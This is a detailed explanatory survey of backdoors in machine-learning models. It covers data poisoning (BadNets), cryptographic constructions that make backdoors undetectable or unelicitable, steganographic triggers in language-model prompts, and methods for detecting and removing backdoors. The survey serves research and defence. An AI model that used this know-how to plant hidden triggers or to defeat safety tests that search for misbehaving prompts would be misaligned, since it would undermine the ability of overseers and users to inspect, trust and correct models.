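# Undetectable and unremovable backdoors in AI models

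## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to defeat one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only on inputs containing a secret trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. The word comes from computer security, where it means a hidden way into a program, but a neural network has no readable source code to search for one. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Whoever runs the training or supplies the examples can therefore shape what the model does.

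Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a simple backdoor in a standard network that identifies the handwritten digit in a small grey image. They copied some of the training images, brightened one or more pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner is dark in every ordinary image, so the mark never appears by accident. They tested a single bright pixel with all 90 pairings of a true digit and a false one. On unmarked images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network trained without the marked copies. On marked images, the network failed to give the planted answer at most 0.09% of the time. Users usually test a model on images held back from training before accepting it, but this test would not reveal the backdoor because none of those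 images has the mark.

The same method worked on road signs. A network trained on doctored pictures classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small yellow square on them. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Part of the effect persisted after retraining on Swedish signs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a less visible kind of trigger. In its example, a bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications that Snoogle has never seen and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a backdoor key, which is secret information that lets it slightly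 change any application so that the classifier approves it, for instance by altering the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would have refused.

Classifiers without backdoors also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 random bits as input and errs on 1% of all possible inputs. A standard result in probability then implies that, for about 99% of inputs, flipping the right 300 or so bits is enough to cause an error. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, work on every input, need far smaller changes when inputs are long, and come with a key that makes the right change easy to compute.

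The planter is the party who inserts the backdoor, the detector tries to tell whether there is one, and the remover tries to destroy it. Someone can also remove a backdoor without suspecting it exists. A trainer who adapts the model to a new job may destroy it by accident, as may a user who compresses the inputs. An attacker like Snoogle wants the backdoor to last so that the key keeps its value, but some planters have legitimate aims. An owner may plant one as a watermark, to prove later that a copied model is theirs. A developer may want a secret off-switch that still works after other people, or the model itself, have tried to remove it.

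### Five tasks

"Defeating" a backdoor can mean any of five things:

- detection, which is deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all;
- trigger recovery, which is working out what the planter's trigger is;
- firing, which is producing an input on which the planted behaviour appears;
- removal, which is making the trigger fail while the model stays good at its job;
- confirmation, which is establishing that the removal worked.

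In practice these can be achieved separately, and work on language models shows that a backdoor can be detected before anyone makes it fire. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a suspect model and a public model that they presume clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on roughly ten thousand harmless prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two models still disagree. One of their test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Disagreement on prompts with the trigger was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On near misses, which did not set off the behaviour, it was still 3.7 above. An auditor could therefore learn roughly where the trigger lies without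 seeing the backdoor fire. A blind audit would be harder, because the researchers had picked a few groups of the test prompts for their closeness to the triggers.

Recovering the exact trigger is a further step, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats separately from whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code.

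A defender can also set off a backdoor without knowing the planter's trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words also triggered the harmful responses in backdoored language models. This makes a backdoor easier to detect but harder to remove. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied two published repair methods to backdoored image classifiers. The original trigger's success rate fell to between 7% and 21%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. They then searched the repaired networks for new triggers and found ones that worked 63% to 87% of the time.

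That result may not be due to the backdoor, because the new triggers could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range, and changes that large can mislead networks with no backdoor. Abad, Franch and their co-authors tried to rule this out by steering the search along the direction in which the original trigger shifts the network's activations. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the new triggers activated the planted behaviour rather than exploiting an unrelated weakness. Either way, a defender who had tested only the old trigger would have declared the networks clean.

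Confirmation is the task that gets the least attention, partly because the usual metric can be computed only by someone who has the trigger. This metric is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme scored a repair by multiplying the fraction of the attack success rate that it eliminated by the fraction of ordinary accuracy that it kept. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The evaluators had the triggers, so they could compute this score, but a bank with a suspect model has no triggered inputs to test. Reese and colleagues conclude that, after a repair, defenders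 "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

Published success rates also overstate how well the defences work. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers in *SoK* and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, while only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

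### Two ways to rig the loan classifier

Poisoned training examples produce loose triggers. A planter who uses cryptography can make tighter ones, and the differences between the five tasks then become much clearer in the loan classifier example. Goldwasser and colleagues give two main designs for such backdoors.

In one of them, Snoogle uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. It adds a routine to the classifier that reads part of each application and takes over the decision whenever it finds a valid signature there. An engineer at the bank who inspects the model may well notice this routine, so detection can succeed. She still cannot write an application that sets it off, because the routine contains only the public half of the key, which can check signatures but not make them. A folder of cleaned applications from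 earlier customers would not help her make another. Trigger recovery and firing therefore both fail, at least if recovery means finding a trigger she could use.

Removing the backdoor is easy, though. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) points out that the user can overwrite the part of the input that holds the signature with zeros or random bits. If Snoogle hides the signature in the low-order digits of the application's numbers, the bank can round those numbers, even if it doesn't suspect a backdoor. But the bank cannot submit a triggered application to confirm that the trigger no longer works. It has to rely on understanding the backdoor's design, because its test results would look just as reassuring if it had rounded the wrong fields.

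Snoogle's other option is to tamper with the random numbers from which training starts. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the rigged model from an honest one, even with access to every weight and all the training data, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Inspecting the model therefore doesn't help the engineer. But unlike the signature version, this backdoor can reveal its key when used. Snoogle activates it by adding the same secret list of numbers to any application, so anyone who has a copy of one application from before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to find the key. They can then activate the backdoor at will and prove to the bank that it exists.

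Or Zamir, one of the paper's four authors, compared scrubbing a model without first looking for a backdoor to using hand sanitizer, since people don't need to know that their hands are dirty to clean them (Quanta Magazine, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*). Someone who scrubs a model this way also can't see afterwards whether it worked.

### The cryptography in plain words

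Here, "cannot" and "no efficient test" rule out only efficient computations. Cryptographers call a computation efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every possible n-bit key takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which is already infeasible at n = 128. A forger with unlimited time could still succeed. Cryptographers assume that no shortcut exists because decades of attacks have failed, but nobody has proved it.

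A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. This definition is useful because an attacker who repeats an attempt with a negligible chance of success as often as time allows still has only a negligible chance of succeeding even once.

Computational indistinguishability combines the two ideas. Suppose one process produces honest models and another produces rigged ones. The two are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test outputs "rigged" equally often on both, up to a negligible difference. The models may still differ greatly in ways that a test with unlimited time would detect.

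A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that everyone else can use to check the signatures. It guarantees that a forger who has obtained signatures on many messages of her choosing still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them.

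Lattice problems concern regular grids of points in spaces with very many dimensions. Finding a short step from one grid point to another seems to be hard, even for quantum computers. In a closely related problem, learning with errors, the task is to find some secret numbers from many linear equations in them, each slightly wrong at random. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the continuous version, where the task is to tell random data that follow an ordinary bell curve from random data with faint stripes in one secret direction. Cryptographers call the striped shape Gaussian pancakes.

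A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. Even if an observer chooses the inputs and collects as many outputs as she has time for, she can do no better than guess the output for a new input. Therefore, no efficient learning algorithm, including neural network training, can learn such a function from examples.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same thing but nobody can work out how. Zamir describes the result as "some long list of crappy lines" that somehow works. The best-studied precise version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs have equal size and compute the same function, no efficient test can determine which of them a given obfuscated program came from.

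## What does "undetectable" mean, and how is it proved?

A test can flag a model as backdoored only if the model differs from what honest training would have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore begin their definition with a training procedure, Train, which the client specifies. Train draws labelled examples from some source of data and outputs a classifier h that answers +1 or −1 to every input, such as "approve" or "refuse" for the bank. A backdoor for Train consists of two efficient algorithms:

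- Backdoor draws examples from the same source and outputs a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and outputs a triggered input x′.

The triggered input must lie within a fixed distance γ of the original and reverse the answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). Distance can mean the number of entries that differ or the Euclidean length of the change. For models that output any number between −1 and +1, the planter also specifies which end of that range Activate should target.

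The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces, whatever the source of data. Black-box undetectability means this holds for a detector that can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability means it holds for a detector that has the complete model, including every weight and connection. Here the terms describe the detector's access to the model, but much of the literature on backdoors uses them for the attacker's.

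An undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably less accurate, because measuring accuracy is itself a test. The definition is about ways of producing models, so it does not apply to a single network on its own. If the bank's engineer believes that one supplier in ten cheats, she should still think there is a one-in-ten chance that hers did after running every efficient test she knows. The definition also requires a known Train to compare with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that random weights from a known distribution provide "a natural null hypothesis", which the fixed weights of a pre-trained model do not.

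Non-replicability is a separate property, about whether seeing the backdoor used helps an attacker who lacks the key. The definition compares two such attackers, an outsider who has only the model and an observer who can also submit inputs to Activate and see the triggered version of each. Each tries to find two inputs within distance γ of each other that get different answers from the model, and the observer may not reuse a triggered input from Activate. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer, there is an efficient outsider who succeeds almost as often.

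Most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, so they could not meet a requirement that nobody be able to find one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare two attackers. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues do impose that requirement, which makes the definition simpler but excludes those classifiers.

The comparative form has the opposite weakness. An outsider can take an approved application and a refused one, turn one into the other a bit at a time, and stop when the answer changes. The applications just before and after that change are a valid pair, and she found them without a key. The definition is therefore meaningful only if honest training leaves no such pairs among the permitted inputs. For the signature construction, the proof establishes something more useful than the definition requires.

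### A checksum as a warm-up

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a backdoor that needs no cryptography. The planter starts with any network N that takes d numbers as input. She divides these numbers into n groups, picks a secret string v of n random bits, and adds a small circuit to the network. For each group, the circuit counts the numbers that are zero or positive and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n results match v, the input passes the checksum, and the network outputs the sign of the input number at a position the planter chose in advance. Otherwise it outputs N's usual answer.

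Suppose there are twelve input numbers in three groups of four, and v is 101. An input with three, two and two non-negative numbers in its groups gives 100, which doesn't match v in the last group, so the input fails. Changing the sign of any one number in that group makes its count odd, and the input passes. In general, the planter changes at most n signs to pass the checksum and at most one more to choose the answer. She doesn't change the size of any number.

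Someone who does not know v has almost no chance of passing. Each group matches a random bit with probability one half, so a given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ for n = 128. A detector who submits a million inputs has at most about a 3 × 10⁻³³ chance of hitting the trigger. If she had submitted a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang, her chance would still be about one in a trillion. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help, because each failed attempt rules out just one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings.

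The checksum is already undetectable to someone who can only query the model, and this does not depend on any unproved assumption. But an engineer who opens the network finds the extra circuit with v inside it, and can then trigger the backdoor herself. Even without opening the network, someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret, because they all satisfy the same n odd-or-even conditions, which are linear equations.

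### Signatures in place of the checksum

The next construction keeps the layout and replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The planter treats each input as three fields: w, which holds most of the data; a single bit y, which encodes the answer she wants; and σ, which has room for an n-bit signature. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

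The circuit contains the public key, and the backdoor key is the secret signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the planter sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ, changing at most n + 1 bits.

It matters that the signature covers y as well as w. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) describes building this backdoor into TinyBERT, a small language model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The last character of the signed text determined the planted answer. If that character had been left unsigned, anyone with one triggered input could have changed it and reused the old signature to get the opposite answer.

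The proof of black-box undetectability shows that a successful detector would be a forger. The original and backdoored classifiers give the same answer to every input that does not contain a valid signature. A detector who only submits inputs can therefore tell them apart only if she submits a valid signature at some point. Suppose she has a program that manages this with more than negligible probability. A forger could then proceed as follows:

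1. She takes the public key of the person whose signature she wants to forge.
2. She builds h̃ from h and this public key, which is possible because the classifier does not contain the secret key.
3. She runs the detector's program, answers its queries with h̃, and checks each query for a valid signature.
4. When a query passes the check, she has a valid signature on a message that the owner of the key never signed.

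Secure signature schemes rule this out, so no such program exists. The construction works for every training procedure.

The same argument proves something stronger. In step 3 the forger could give the program the full description of h̃, since she already has it. So even an engineer who reads every weight cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The engineer can still see the verification circuit, however, and the theorem does not cover detectors that inspect the weights. Van Harskamp's thesis blurs this distinction by calling a backdoor white-box undetectable if an observer with full access to the model cannot find a triggered input. The signature backdoor would meet that definition even though the engineer can see the circuit.

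To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues show how an outsider can imitate an observer. The outsider generates a pair of signing keys, puts the public key into the model, and runs the observer's program on the result. Because she holds the matching secret key, she can produce all the triggered inputs the program requests. The pair of inputs that the program outputs cannot depend on a new signature, since that would be a forgery. It must exploit an ordinary weakness of the underlying classifier, so it also works on the original model, and the observer gains nothing from seeing the triggered inputs.

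This step requires a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. Some ordinary schemes prevent forgeries on new messages but allow anyone to alter an existing signature into another valid one on the same message. An observer could then turn one triggered input into a slightly different one. Strongly unforgeable schemes prevent this too, and they need no stronger assumption than ordinary ones.

Black-box undetectability compares only the models' answers, so a backdoor can satisfy the definition and still be noticeable in other ways. Van Harskamp's signatures add 256 characters to the end of a text, which counts as a small change if the text is long enough but is conspicuous to a human reader. He also built a version that disguises the signature check as ordinary neural-network arithmetic. It took 3.24 seconds to process a batch of sentences that the unmodified model processed in 0.49 seconds, so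 timing the model could reveal the backdoor. Van Harskamp expects the delay to matter less in larger models, where the check would account for a smaller share of the computation.

To disguise a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote its check for a lattice-based signature as a four-layer network that uses only threshold units and sine functions. This network looks more natural than an arbitrary circuit, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. They also considered obfuscating the circuit, but noted that indistinguishability obfuscation does not by itself guarantee white-box undetectability.

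### A backdoor in the random numbers

A planter who wants to survive inspection can avoid adding a circuit altogether. For their white-box construction, Goldwasser and colleagues use Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007 for training networks with one hidden layer. Each of the m hidden units has a vector gᵢ of d numbers, drawn at random from the standard bell curve, and a random offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. Training never changes these. For an input x, the unit computes a feature

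φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Training chooses only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier's answer is the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

The planter picks a secret vector s as her backdoor key. She then draws the vectors gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −12.5. She does everything else honestly. She can trigger the backdoor on any input by adding s to that input.

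Adding s to x adds ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ to the number in the inner brackets. The cosine changes sign when this number grows by a whole number plus a half. If the number was 0.1, the feature was cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. Adding 3.5 to the number changes the feature to cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81. The same happens to all m features at once, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever output weights training produced, and the answer flips.

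Because ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is only close to a half-integer, each feature is slightly off. These errors could add up and prevent the flip if the weighted sum started near zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps the sum at least a small distance from zero on valid inputs, and the planter can keep the combined error below that distance. If the assumption fails for some inputs, the backdoor still works on the others.

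The key changes only k of the d input numbers, and its length is 2√k. The planter can set k to any fixed root of d. With d = 10,000 and k equal to the square root of d, the key changes 100 numbers and is 20 units long. Along the direction of s, the vectors gᵢ then form Gaussian pancakes, which are thin stripes 0.05 apart. About eighty stripes fit within two standard deviations of the centre. The stripes are so fine that the average and variance along this direction are almost exactly those of a normal distribution, so existing detection methods that look for directions with unusual variance find nothing.

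Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to rule out all efficient tests, including ones nobody has thought of. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random bell-curve vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. The solver must decide whether z is random or is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error, for some secret s. In 2021, Joan Bruna and three co-authors proved that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. If one keeps only the pairs in which z is close to one half, the remaining vectors y are striped in exactly the way the planter needs. An adapted version of the 2021 proof shows that recognising striped vectors is hard too.

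Suppose someone has an efficient test that distinguishes backdoored networks from honest ones. She could then use it to tell whether m vectors are all ordinary or all striped. She would use the vectors as the first layer of a network, draw the offsets, train the output weights on real data and apply her test. This produces exactly an honest network if the vectors are ordinary and exactly a backdoored one if they are striped. She could therefore solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

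This proof does not depend on how training chooses the output weights, so it also covers methods designed to resist adversarial examples. It holds even if the bank sees the random numbers. Snoogle could plant the backdoor and still give the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that they are genuinely random.

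Shrinking the key to get a smaller trigger weakens the guarantee, because it makes the underlying lattice problem easier. The guarantee then depends on how hard that problem is in k dimensions rather than d, which in the example above means 100 dimensions rather than 10,000.

The other weakness, as in the loan example, is that a single triggered input can give away the key. The signature backdoor's triggered inputs don't reveal its key, but someone who inspects the model's weights can detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor in a natural training procedure could avoid both problems.

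They also sketch a version for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier averages the values ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The planter draws the vectors gᵢ so that they vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input numbers. Moving an input along this direction makes the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ spread out more, which raises the average above the threshold. The backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes". Detecting the extra variation is a case of sparse PCA, a problem that is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of acquaintances from one in which someone has secretly made a small group all know each other.

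### Does the key give its holder any power?

In the Fourier construction, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the key works and that nobody can detect the backdoor. They do not prove that people without the key are worse at fooling the classifier. They argue that ordinary adversarial examples require changes of about √d, whereas the key needs much smaller ones. But the probability result for √d, which applies to every classifier, shows only that changes of that size always suffice, so a particular classifier may be far easier to fool.

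In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the planter of the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best that an efficient attacker can achieve without it. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage, but the 2022 backdoor's strength is below 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out this weakness.

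Their formal definition of strength concerns a different kind of attack, in which the attacker looks for distant inputs with nearly equal outputs. For attacks that flip the model's answer, the natural comparison is how much each attacker must change the input. A rough calculation suggests that the planter needs a much larger change than an attacker without the key. If an input moves by a distance r in any ordinary direction, the correlation between its old and new features is about exp(−2π²r²). For r = 0.5, this is less than 1%, so the step scrambles the features almost completely, even if it changes only one input number. An attacker who can query the model can try such steps until the answer flips. The planter's key, in the example with 10,000 input numbers, is 20 units long. Training might produce output weights that make the classifier steadier than this calculation implies, but the gap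 is wide.

Van Harskamp's experiments are further evidence of this. He trained a small Fourier network to decide whether points lie inside a circle, and it was 99.31% accurate despite the backdoor. Adding the key to every input cut the accuracy to 6.62%, while adding random noise on a similar scale cut it to 50.19%. The key is clearly more reliable than one random attempt, but if noise flips an answer about half the time, an attacker without the key needs only about two attempts on average. The experiment can't test undetectability, because the lattice problem is hard only in many dimensions and this task has far too few.

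In his ReLU network, noise reduced accuracy from 52.83% to 43.38%, slightly more damage than the key, which reduced it to 45.30%. This is weak evidence because the network was barely better than guessing, but the mathematics suggests a similar problem. The average of the ReLU values over many random vectors depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone can raise the average by making the input longer. In the 2022 construction, the extra variation along the secret direction is at most as large as the normal variation, so someone without the key can match the planter with a step at most about 1.4 times as long.

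The criticism does not affect the proof of undetectability. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored Fourier network from an honest one, whether or not the key is useful. Together, the two results imply that honest networks of this type are just as easy to fool, because if an efficient attack succeeded more often on backdoored networks, anyone could detect them by running it.

This weakens the claim that the backdoor gives Snoogle exclusive control. Customers who could query the bank's classifier would not need a profile-cleaning service, because they could find smaller changes themselves. The key would still be useful to someone who cannot query the classifier, since the same fixed change works on every input without any searching. The result is also a poor illustration of another conclusion from 2022, that a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from one that resists adversarial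 examples. That conclusion applies to any robust training method with an undetectable backdoor, but anyone can fool this network, so it is not robust.

The criticism doesn't fully apply to the signature backdoor, because nobody without the key can trigger it, even with full access to the weights. An attacker without the key may still fool the underlying classifier in ordinary ways, so the advantage of having the key depends on how robust that classifier was.

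Definitions that omit this comparison can become trivial. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) calls a backdoor in a two-answer classifier undetectable if its holder can find, for every input, a distant input with the same answer, and if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honest one. But anyone can find such an input when there are only two answers. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this by including strength in their definition and counting a backdoor as meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. Their construction for deeper networks meets this condition.

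## Do the proofs reach modern deep networks?

The white-box proof of 2022 covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. A modern network has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Proving that backdoored networks look like honest ones requires a description of how honest weights are distributed, and nobody can write down the distribution that training produces. Later constructions get around this obstacle in different ways, but each has a drawback.

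Two papers change what counts as an honest model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate every model before releasing it. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the honest model is an ordinary one with random noise added to its weights. Bogdanov and colleagues keep the first layer random and train the rest. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues use ordinary trained image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), but they can only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

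| Construction | Networks | Assumption | Undetectability | Removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest suppliers obfuscate theirs | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | White-box, proved against efficient tests | None |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer and limited distortion | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | White-box, proved against all tests | None |
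| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pre-trained image classifiers with added noise | Hardness of sparse PCA | White-box, proved against efficient tests | Fine-tuning, with inconsistent results |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained convolutional networks and vision transformers | The buyer has no clean model and cannot train one | White-box, conjectured | Pruning, clipping, noise, fine-tuning and fine-pruning |

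### When honest models are obfuscated too

In the setting of Kalavasis and colleagues, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. The conversion rounds the inputs, but keeping more digits reduces the error. A supplier who plants a backdoor does the same but adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it. The check reads the lowest-order digits of the input, which hold a password and a digital signature of the remaining digits. If both are correct, the network gives the answer the supplier wants.

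The circuit must recognise the password without containing it. The planter therefore uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. She stores only the stretched version of her password. When an input arrives, the circuit stretches the password in it and compares the result with the stored string. The proof that this is undetectable has three steps:

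1. Replace the stored string with a truly random one of the same length. No efficient test can notice, because the generator's outputs look random.
2. With 128-bit passwords, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The chance that any password matches the random string is therefore at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If none does, the check always fails, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one.
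3. By the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation, the obfuscated circuit with the useless check looks like the obfuscated honest circuit, and so does the one with the working check.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left this combination of properties as an open problem in 2022, although they had asked for it in a natural training procedure.

The method also extends to language models. Text has no low-order digits, so the planter uses steganography to hide the password in the wording of the prompt. In the paper's example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling of it stands for 1. A prompt containing the password activates a second, malicious model inside the first. A random 128-bit password would need about 64 typos, which a human reader could hardly miss. However, the typos are only an illustration, and the theorem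 assumes that a suitable encoding exists. This version has no signature, so anyone who sees a triggering prompt and knows the encoding can reuse the password.

The theorem shows that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like an honest obfuscated network. Its main limit is that suppliers do not obfuscate their networks this way. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have reasons to, since obfuscation would protect trade secrets and private training data, much as Microsoft distributes Office without its source code. But indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and a bank that wants to inspect its loan classifier can refuse an obfuscated one. The result is better read as a warning about accepting obfuscated models than as evidence that ordinary deep networks can hide a backdoor this well. Even with an obfuscated model, Kalavasis and colleagues concede,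 a user could disrupt the trigger by adding noise to the inputs or by having another language model correct the typos.

### Triggers that nobody can elicit

Andis Draguns and three co-authors (2024) pursued a different goal in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, they compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules and put these directly into the model's weights. The resulting backdoor is called unelicitable because no efficient attacker can find an input that activates it, even with access to every weight.

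This defeats safety tests that search for prompts on which a model misbehaves, including automated searches guided by the weights. The 2022 signature backdoor also defeats these tests, but neither backdoor is fully white-box undetectable. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Ngo and two co-authors (2025) have since extended the signature backdoor to image classification, but only with the black-box guarantee.

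### A random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability so far, for networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a random matrix to produce a shorter list of m numbers. The entries of the matrix come from a standard bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
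- The inputs come from a bounded range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The third constraint is mild, because computers store data with limited precision anyway. The first has precedents, since engineers already shrink data with random compression, which roughly preserves the distances between data points. The second is more restrictive. It excludes ordinary ReLU units, though it allows "leaky" ones that multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. It also prevents later layers from shortening the list, so a typical classifier, which ends with one output for each of a few classes, would probably violate it.

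The key lets its holder change an input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, whereas Snoogle could reverse the loan classifier's answer. Two different inputs collide if their outputs are within a small distance δ of each other. In a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match, a collision could produce a false match.

To plant the backdoor, she picks a key z, a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. She then draws the rows of the first matrix at random, but only from rows whose product with z is almost zero. For an ordinary row with 784 entries, this product would typically be around 28 in size. She trains the other layers honestly. To activate the backdoor on an input x, she adds z to it. The first layer maps z to almost zero, so its outputs for x and x + z are nearly identical, and the later layers cannot make them differ by much.

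The planted matrix looks like an honestly generated one because honestly generated matrices have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s, and some will almost cancel against every row by chance, if "almost" is not too strict. The planter knows one because she chose it first. Her method slightly favours matrices with more of these keys, which is the only statistical trace it leaves.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the trace by total variation distance, the largest difference that any test, however slow, could show between the two kinds of model. They prove that this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a first layer with a million inputs and a thousand outputs, that is about 0.03. Given a model equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a detector with unlimited computing power would then guess correctly at most about 52% of the time. A simple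 test that adds up the squares of all the matrix entries comes close to this limit. The sum tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix because each row has lost its component along z. The detector's advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. In exchange, the guarantee doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

The advantage of having the key does depend on cryptography. For collisions, the backdoor's strength is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key, divided by the largest gap that the key ever leaves. The theorem puts the strength at no less than roughly

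2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. Depth reduces it, since each layer of leaky units with the usual factor of 0.01 can add a factor of 100 to β. In the example with a million inputs, however, ten such layers would still leave a strength of more than 2⁹⁰⁰, if the layers' matrices distorted distances very little.

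An attacker without the key fails to find two colliding inputs because their difference would be a list of whole numbers that the first layer sends almost to zero, and finding such a list is as hard as certain hard lattice problems. The later layers must not bring distant points together, or she might find collisions there without attacking the first layer. As with the Fourier backdoor of 2022, though, a single triggered input can reveal the key.

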